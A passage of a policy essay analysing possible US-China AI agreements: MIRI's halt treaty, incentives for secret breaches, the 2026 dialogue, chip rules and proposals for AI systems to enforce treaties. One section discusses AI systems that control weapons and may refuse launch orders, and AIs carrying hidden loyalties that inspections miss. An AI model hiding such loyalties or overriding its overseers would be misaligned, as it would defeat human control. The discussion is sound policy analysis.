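The draft offers two ways around this veto. First, each country keeps using its own spies and satellites, and the treaty requires the other not to interfere with them. Second, a government with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act without the council's approval. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but as a last resort it may sabotage or bomb the project. It must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat is gone. All parties agree not to retaliate against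 an attack that meets these conditions.

This clause would turn the threat of mutual sabotage into a treaty right. The advantage is that governments would know what might provoke an attack and how the attack should end. But a country that is bombed by mistake may not accept that the evidence was credible, and nobody could make it keep its promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

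The draft deals better with open withdrawal. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, let the United States leave on six months' notice and then build whatever missile defenses it liked.

### Why a halt makes a secret breach more valuable

In a race, a small secret project is unlikely to matter because larger projects will finish first, but under a halt it would have no competition. Suppose a decisive system is two years away at full speed and a hidden project works at a tenth of that speed. The project would take 20 years, so it would lose a race. Under a halt, if a new algorithm cut the 20 years to five, the project could win before anyone found it.

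A halt therefore increases the chance that an undetected breach will bring permanent victory. In the repeated game described earlier, a state with a discount factor of 0.9 cheats if it thinks that chance is above 44%. Even an honest government may worry that its rival has made this calculation. MIRI's draft warns that leaders may have to weigh the risk that someone else has a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

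An open breach might also succeed quickly, because the draft leaves existing chips in use. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. The draft instead keeps today's AI services running and relies on monitoring and the threat of attack.

MIRI mainly replies that cheating would not bring victory, because a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, including its makers. This argument deters a government from cheating only if the government believes it. Suppose a government values permanent dominance at 10, human extinction at −20, and keeping the agreement at 0. If it expects a breach to produce a superintelligence, it will expect to gain by cheating as long as it puts the risk of extinction below one-third. If it values extinction at −90, a perceived risk above 10% is enough to deter it. By MIRI's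 own account, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

*AI 2040* proposes slowing AI development, without stopping it, to make cheating less valuable. Both countries would raise a common limit on AI capabilities at the same rate, so their monitored systems would keep improving and a hidden project would have to catch up with them. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a project using the missing 1.5% of China's chips would need more than a decade to gain a DSA. The plan also answers much of Goldstein and Salib's objection to disarmament, because the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

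But the plan's openness could also help a secret project. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. A hidden project could then use every published improvement and use its own chips only for training. Keeping the research secret would prevent this but make the declared projects harder to verify.

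A halt also has to end at some point. MIRI suggests lifting it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI safety problems and a globally monitored AI project exists. The two countries would then have to decide who controls that project and its products, which a joint laboratory is meant to settle at the start.

### AI systems that hold the weapons

Rival powers have never trusted any global institution with enough military force to enforce their treaties. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that AI systems could enforce the treaties instead. The title refers to the "Thucydides trap", the danger that a declining power will attack a rising one.

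The two countries' AI systems would first negotiate a settlement that both sides preferred to continued competition. Both governments would then give up their independent military power to an AI system they both trusted, which would control the weapons and apply the agreed rules indefinitely. The essay's closest precedent is the American states, which gave control of military force to a federal government.

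Giving enforcement to AI systems could solve two problems that prevented earlier bargains. In Powell's lottery for a prize that cannot be divided, the loser might fight rather than accept the result, but could not do so if an AI system controlled both sides' weapons. A trusted system could also examine both countries' secret programs without revealing either to the other. If each government put its own chance of winning at 65%, the system could show them that at least one was wrong.

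Each government would still have to keep a promise to hand over all its weapons and not build more in secret. The order of the handover would matter, as it did in 1946.

*AI 2040* includes a more limited version. Around 2040, once people are confident that AI systems are safe, the systems take control of the nuclear missiles and can refuse an order to launch them, while human governments continue to make ordinary policy. If the systems would refuse to fire a winner's weapons at the loser, the winner could not credibly threaten to use them. But it could still exclude the loser in other ways, for instance by cutting off its chip supply.

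To trust the enforcing system, a government would have to verify both the system and the tools used to check it. Examining a model's weights doesn't reveal exactly how it will behave, and one side might secretly tamper with a system that both had trained. *Freeing Thucydides* responds that the two sides need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. Their AI systems could inspect each other's weights, train a successor together or keep its weights in joint custody.

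Several imperfect inspections may be enough if they are independent. If each of three inspections has a 20% chance of missing a hidden loyalty to one side, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all miss the same things, the chance is still 20%. Even that might be tolerable to avoid a war, since a rival in the earlier signaling game accepted up to a 37.5% chance of exclusion rather than fight.

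This reply is less convincing to a laggard, because the leader's more advanced AI might hide something that the laggard's AI could not find. The laggard would probably need inspection systems about as capable as the AI they were inspecting. A joint laboratory could provide them, but then the two sides would have to share the technology before they could rely on AI enforcement.

One side might also win before such a system exists. *Freeing Thucydides* treats this as plausible, since AI could let one country outgrow the rest. The author expects that as a country neared a decisive advantage, others would have more reason to negotiate with it or threaten it, which could force a settlement, though perhaps a very unequal one. A commenter on the essay objects that a government might find the risk of losing intolerable and start a war instead. The leader might also respond to threats by working faster.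 This objection is hard to answer because an AI able to enforce a treaty between great powers may also be able to win the race for whichever country builds it first.

Even a successful settlement could make an unfair distribution of power permanent. A side that was likely to win would ask for the larger share, and the enforcing system would preserve it forever. A side that was behind but expected to catch up would want to wait, while a side that was ahead but expected to lose ground would want to sign at once. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could also take everything from everyone else and make that permanent.

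*Freeing Thucydides* offers a partial answer to this problem: the parties could leave some matters open if they valued a flexible future. Drafters could limit the system to preventing a few acts, such as armed attacks and the seizure of data centers, and require both sides to renew its powers every ten years. But a renewal date would let the stronger side recover its weapons by refusing to renew, so drafters would have to choose between a settlement that might become unjust and one that might not last.

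### What must be true on the day of signing

The table lists the main conditions for each proposal.

| Proposal | Position of the two sides | What they must be able to check | What their leaders must believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | Close enough for the leader to accept a roughly equal split of chips | That neither is running a better project in secret | A secure share is worth more than a chance at dominance |
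| Sharing older discoveries | Often a moderate gap | Large-scale cheating, at least | Transformative AI is still far off, and losing will be tolerable |
| Halt | No dangerous system exists yet | Chips, training runs and research | Superintelligence would endanger whoever built it |
| Enforcement by AI | Neither has a decisive advantage | The system's loyalties and any hidden weapons | AI can safely control weapons |

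The conditions for a halt and for AI enforcement may never hold at the same time. MIRI's draft is meant for a world without dangerous AI. If a system already existed that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would require more intrusive inspections. AI enforcement needs systems that are capable and trustworthy enough to hold weapons. In the period after dangerous AI exists but before such systems do, rivals would have to share the technology, slow it down together or keep racing.

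*AI 2040* tries to fill this gap by combining the proposals. The two countries first trace and monitor their chips, then develop AI slowly under a common limit and share the resulting systems with everyone, and finally give AI control of the nuclear missiles. The earlier steps would make the later ones easier because neither side would have a secret lead when it came time to build the enforcing system.

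*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the AI Futures Project's plan is only half a deal because it has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to agree on when to raise the limit and when an AI system was safe enough to control missiles. If each had a veto, the side happier with the current balance of power could block the next step. The drafters could reduce this problem by setting a schedule in advance and letting either side delay a step for a fixed time, but not cancel it.

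Each government must also be able to carry out what it signs. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president could not simply reorganize the AI industry to suit a treaty. Private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, and owners can challenge the government in court. MIRI's draft suggests that the United States could take control of chips through eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. Congress would need to pass the necessary laws and set aside the money before the treaty took effect. Otherwise, lawsuits could make the United States miss the 120-day deadline for moving its chips and so breach the treaty.

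## Applying the tests to the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither has promised to limit what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

### What each government says it wants

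The American government wants to stay ahead. President Trump repeated in September 2026 that whoever wins in AI wins, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, calls the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

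China's leaders talk more about cooperation. At the Washington summit in September, President Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. A commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), urges both countries to give up zero-sum thinking and warns that technology barriers make innovation more expensive. The warning is obviously aimed at American export controls, though the commentary does not name them.

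These statements are weak evidence of how either country would behave after winning. A country that is behind benefits from shared technology and open markets, so China would probably say the same things whatever it planned to do with a lead.

The statements from either side that come closest to a non-exclusion promise are very general. According to the 2026 US National Defense Strategy, as quoted in Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), a "decent peace" is possible on terms that favor Americans but that China can also "accept and live under". In November, Xi called for mutual respect and peaceful coexistence among major countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). A non-exclusion agreement would fit both statements, but neither specifies what the winner of an AI race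 must not do.

A promise to respect sovereignty would also raise the question of Taiwan, which China claims and which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting, reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan independence. If the agreement did not specify whether it covered Taiwan, China could call American military aid to the island a breach, and the United States could say the same of a Chinese blockade.

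### The September agreement

The new dialogue began within trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng first discussed AI in these talks at a September round in New York, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing in CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with another exchange due in November.

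ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is no evidence that either government expects systems far beyond human ability, or a DSA.

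The agreement leaves most of the details open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent described the channel as a way for each side to promptly warn the other about its own models. The commission under the ABM Treaty was more useful for enforcement because it let each side question the other's activities.

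The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum could matter more than the AI channel if one side mistook an accident for an attack.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

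### What happened in November

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on November 19.

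It is unclear whether the planned November exchange took place as a separate session, or whether the officials shared any testing methods. The governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the exchange. On November 24, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange only as scheduled for that month, and suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

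Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The official Chinese account includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

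Even a precise version of the military pledge would not prevent exclusion, because it only concerns who makes the decision. A president who personally ordered AI systems to disable every Chinese data center would be keeping the pledge. The pledge is more useful against accidents, such as an automated system misreading a radar signal and returning fire.

Trump, Xi and President Putin also met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments. China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries' arsenals. It could object for the same reason to a limit on AI chips that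 preserved an American advantage.

### The rule on remote access to chips

Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not import by renting computing power from overseas data centers. Under the new rule, these data centers need a license to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

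China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to develop its own chips, and that its chipmakers were probably many years behind.

The chip rule is not exclusion as defined here, because a later administration could reverse it and it leaves China free to make its own chips. But if the United States gained a DSA and made such restrictions permanent, they could help deny China any chance to recover. China therefore has some reason to see the rule as evidence of how the United States would use a larger lead.

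The rule may also reduce American leverage. While Chinese companies rent chips abroad, the United States can threaten to end their access if China breaks an agreement. Once the United States has cut off that access, it can no longer make the threat, though it could offer to restore access as part of a deal.

### The four tests

In the table, "supported" means public evidence points to yes, "doubtful" means it points to no, and "unknown" means it does not settle the question.

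| Question | United States | China | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it sign a general promise? | Unknown | Supported | Official wording from either side on what a winner may do |
| Would it sign an agreement with inspections and chip limits? | Doubtful | Unknown | An offer to let the other side count its chips |
| Would it keep its promise after winning? | Doubtful | Doubtful | A large deposit abroad, or cuts in its own chips that it could not quickly reverse |
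| Would it openly attack the other's AI projects? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Signs that its leaders expect a sudden and permanent shift in power |
| Would it secretly sabotage them? | Unknown | Unknown | A confirmed attack on a training run, or a mutual ban that survived a serious dispute |
| Could it detect a breach and respond in time? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Successful trials of inspections, and evidence that breakout would take longer than a response |

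China's public statements suggest it would sign a general promise. Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose such agreements, also think China strongly wants arms control for AI. The United States might sign too, since it accepted a vague military pledge in Shenzhen without slowing down. But Kratsios's warning about global governance suggests the United States would resist a permanent inspection body. China has not said whether it would admit inspectors to its data centers.

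The two sides may also disagree about their chances of winning. In the signing calculation, the United States would demand at least 7 out of 10 if it put its own chance at 80%. China would accept the remaining 3 only if it put its own chance at 40% or less. Bessent's view that Chinese chips are many years behind could support the American estimate. But China's best released models are only months behind, so Chinese leaders could reasonably put their chance above 40%, in which case no split would satisfy both sides.

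Neither government has set up a penalty for itself if it wins and then breaks its promise. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029, but an agreement would have to bind his successor too. Xi may stay in office longer, but no Chinese court or opposition party could make the government keep its promise.

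Dodge and Hochberg argue that the rule of law makes the United States more likely than China to keep a treaty. This is a reasonable argument about ordinary compliance, such as whether each side's companies would obey a limit on training. It gives less reason to expect that an American president with a DSA would comply, given how easily presidents have worked around the War Powers Resolution.

An open attack looks unlikely while both countries have nuclear weapons and neither seems to expect a sudden defeat. The chip rule could make China more fearful. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access completely. If Chinese leaders concluded they could never catch up,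 they would have more reason to act early. But slower Chinese progress would give the United States less reason to attack, so the effect on the overall risk is uncertain.

Secret sabotage is harder to judge because the public would rarely learn about it. Nothing the two governments have announced forbids it.

Both sides would struggle to detect a breach because they have not agreed to any inspections. The incident channel depends on each government reporting its own problems, so it would not reveal a secret training run that went well.

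The channel could still reduce false alarms. In the earlier repeated game, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per period, restraint was worthwhile only if a cheater's chance of permanent victory was at most 27%. If the channel halved the false-alarm chance to 2.5%, that limit would rise to 34%. The channel would reduce false alarms only if each side believed the other's explanations, which the two governments could test with minor incidents before a serious one occurs.

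The chip rule could make detection harder. When Chinese companies buy or rent American chips, the sellers and data centers keep records that the United States can check. If the companies switch to Chinese chips, most of the records will be inside China. The United States might then know less about China's computing power, unless China agreed to inspections.

### Whether arms control fits AI

Dodge and Hochberg argue that treating AI like a weapon is a category error. Arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology whose uses inspectors cannot tell apart. They also expect China to cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War. (A note in the paper acknowledges that the AI system Claude largely wrote its section on the current state of AI, which contains the argument about inspection.)

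They propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and remote computing, and develop their own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of these supplies could last another five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's objection to verification, like Vaynman and Volpe's argument, is weaker against a limit on chips. Export controls also require the United States to know where advanced chips are and who uses them, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggling and loopholes in the current controls. Export controls do have the advantage of not needing China's consent. But they only postpone the problem if China can make its own advanced chips in ten years, and meanwhile they give China more reason to fear exclusion.

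Other analysts see room for limited agreements. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for AI cooperation as promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the military dialogue and regular contact between officials could make stability less dependent on the two leaders. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested starting with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust.

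Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is more cautious. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Her view seems closest to the evidence so far, since the two governments have agreed on warnings and conversations but not on anything that would slow either down.

Gradual trust-building is worth trying, but some of it is irrelevant to non-exclusion. Keeping a promise to buy soybeans shows little about what a government would do with a DSA. An agreement to count the chips at one data center in each country would be a better test, because both governments would have to reveal something valuable. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

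### What companies can promise

American AI companies have gone further than their government in calling for restraint. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

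If the American lead were six months and China did not slow down, two 90-day waits could use it up. The companies therefore have a reason to want China to accept similar rules, but they cannot negotiate a treaty.

AI companies may not be free to coordinate with each other. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders broke antitrust law by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law that limits the pace of AI development for every company. That limit would also be easier to include in a treaty.

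A company's promise would not bind its government. Anthropic could refuse to let its models help exclude China, but the government could turn to another developer or build its own system. A future president could also try to compel a company to cooperate. Chinese leaders would have even less reason to rely on a company's promise if they assumed, as Chinese military researchers did with AlphaGo, that the company was an extension of the state.
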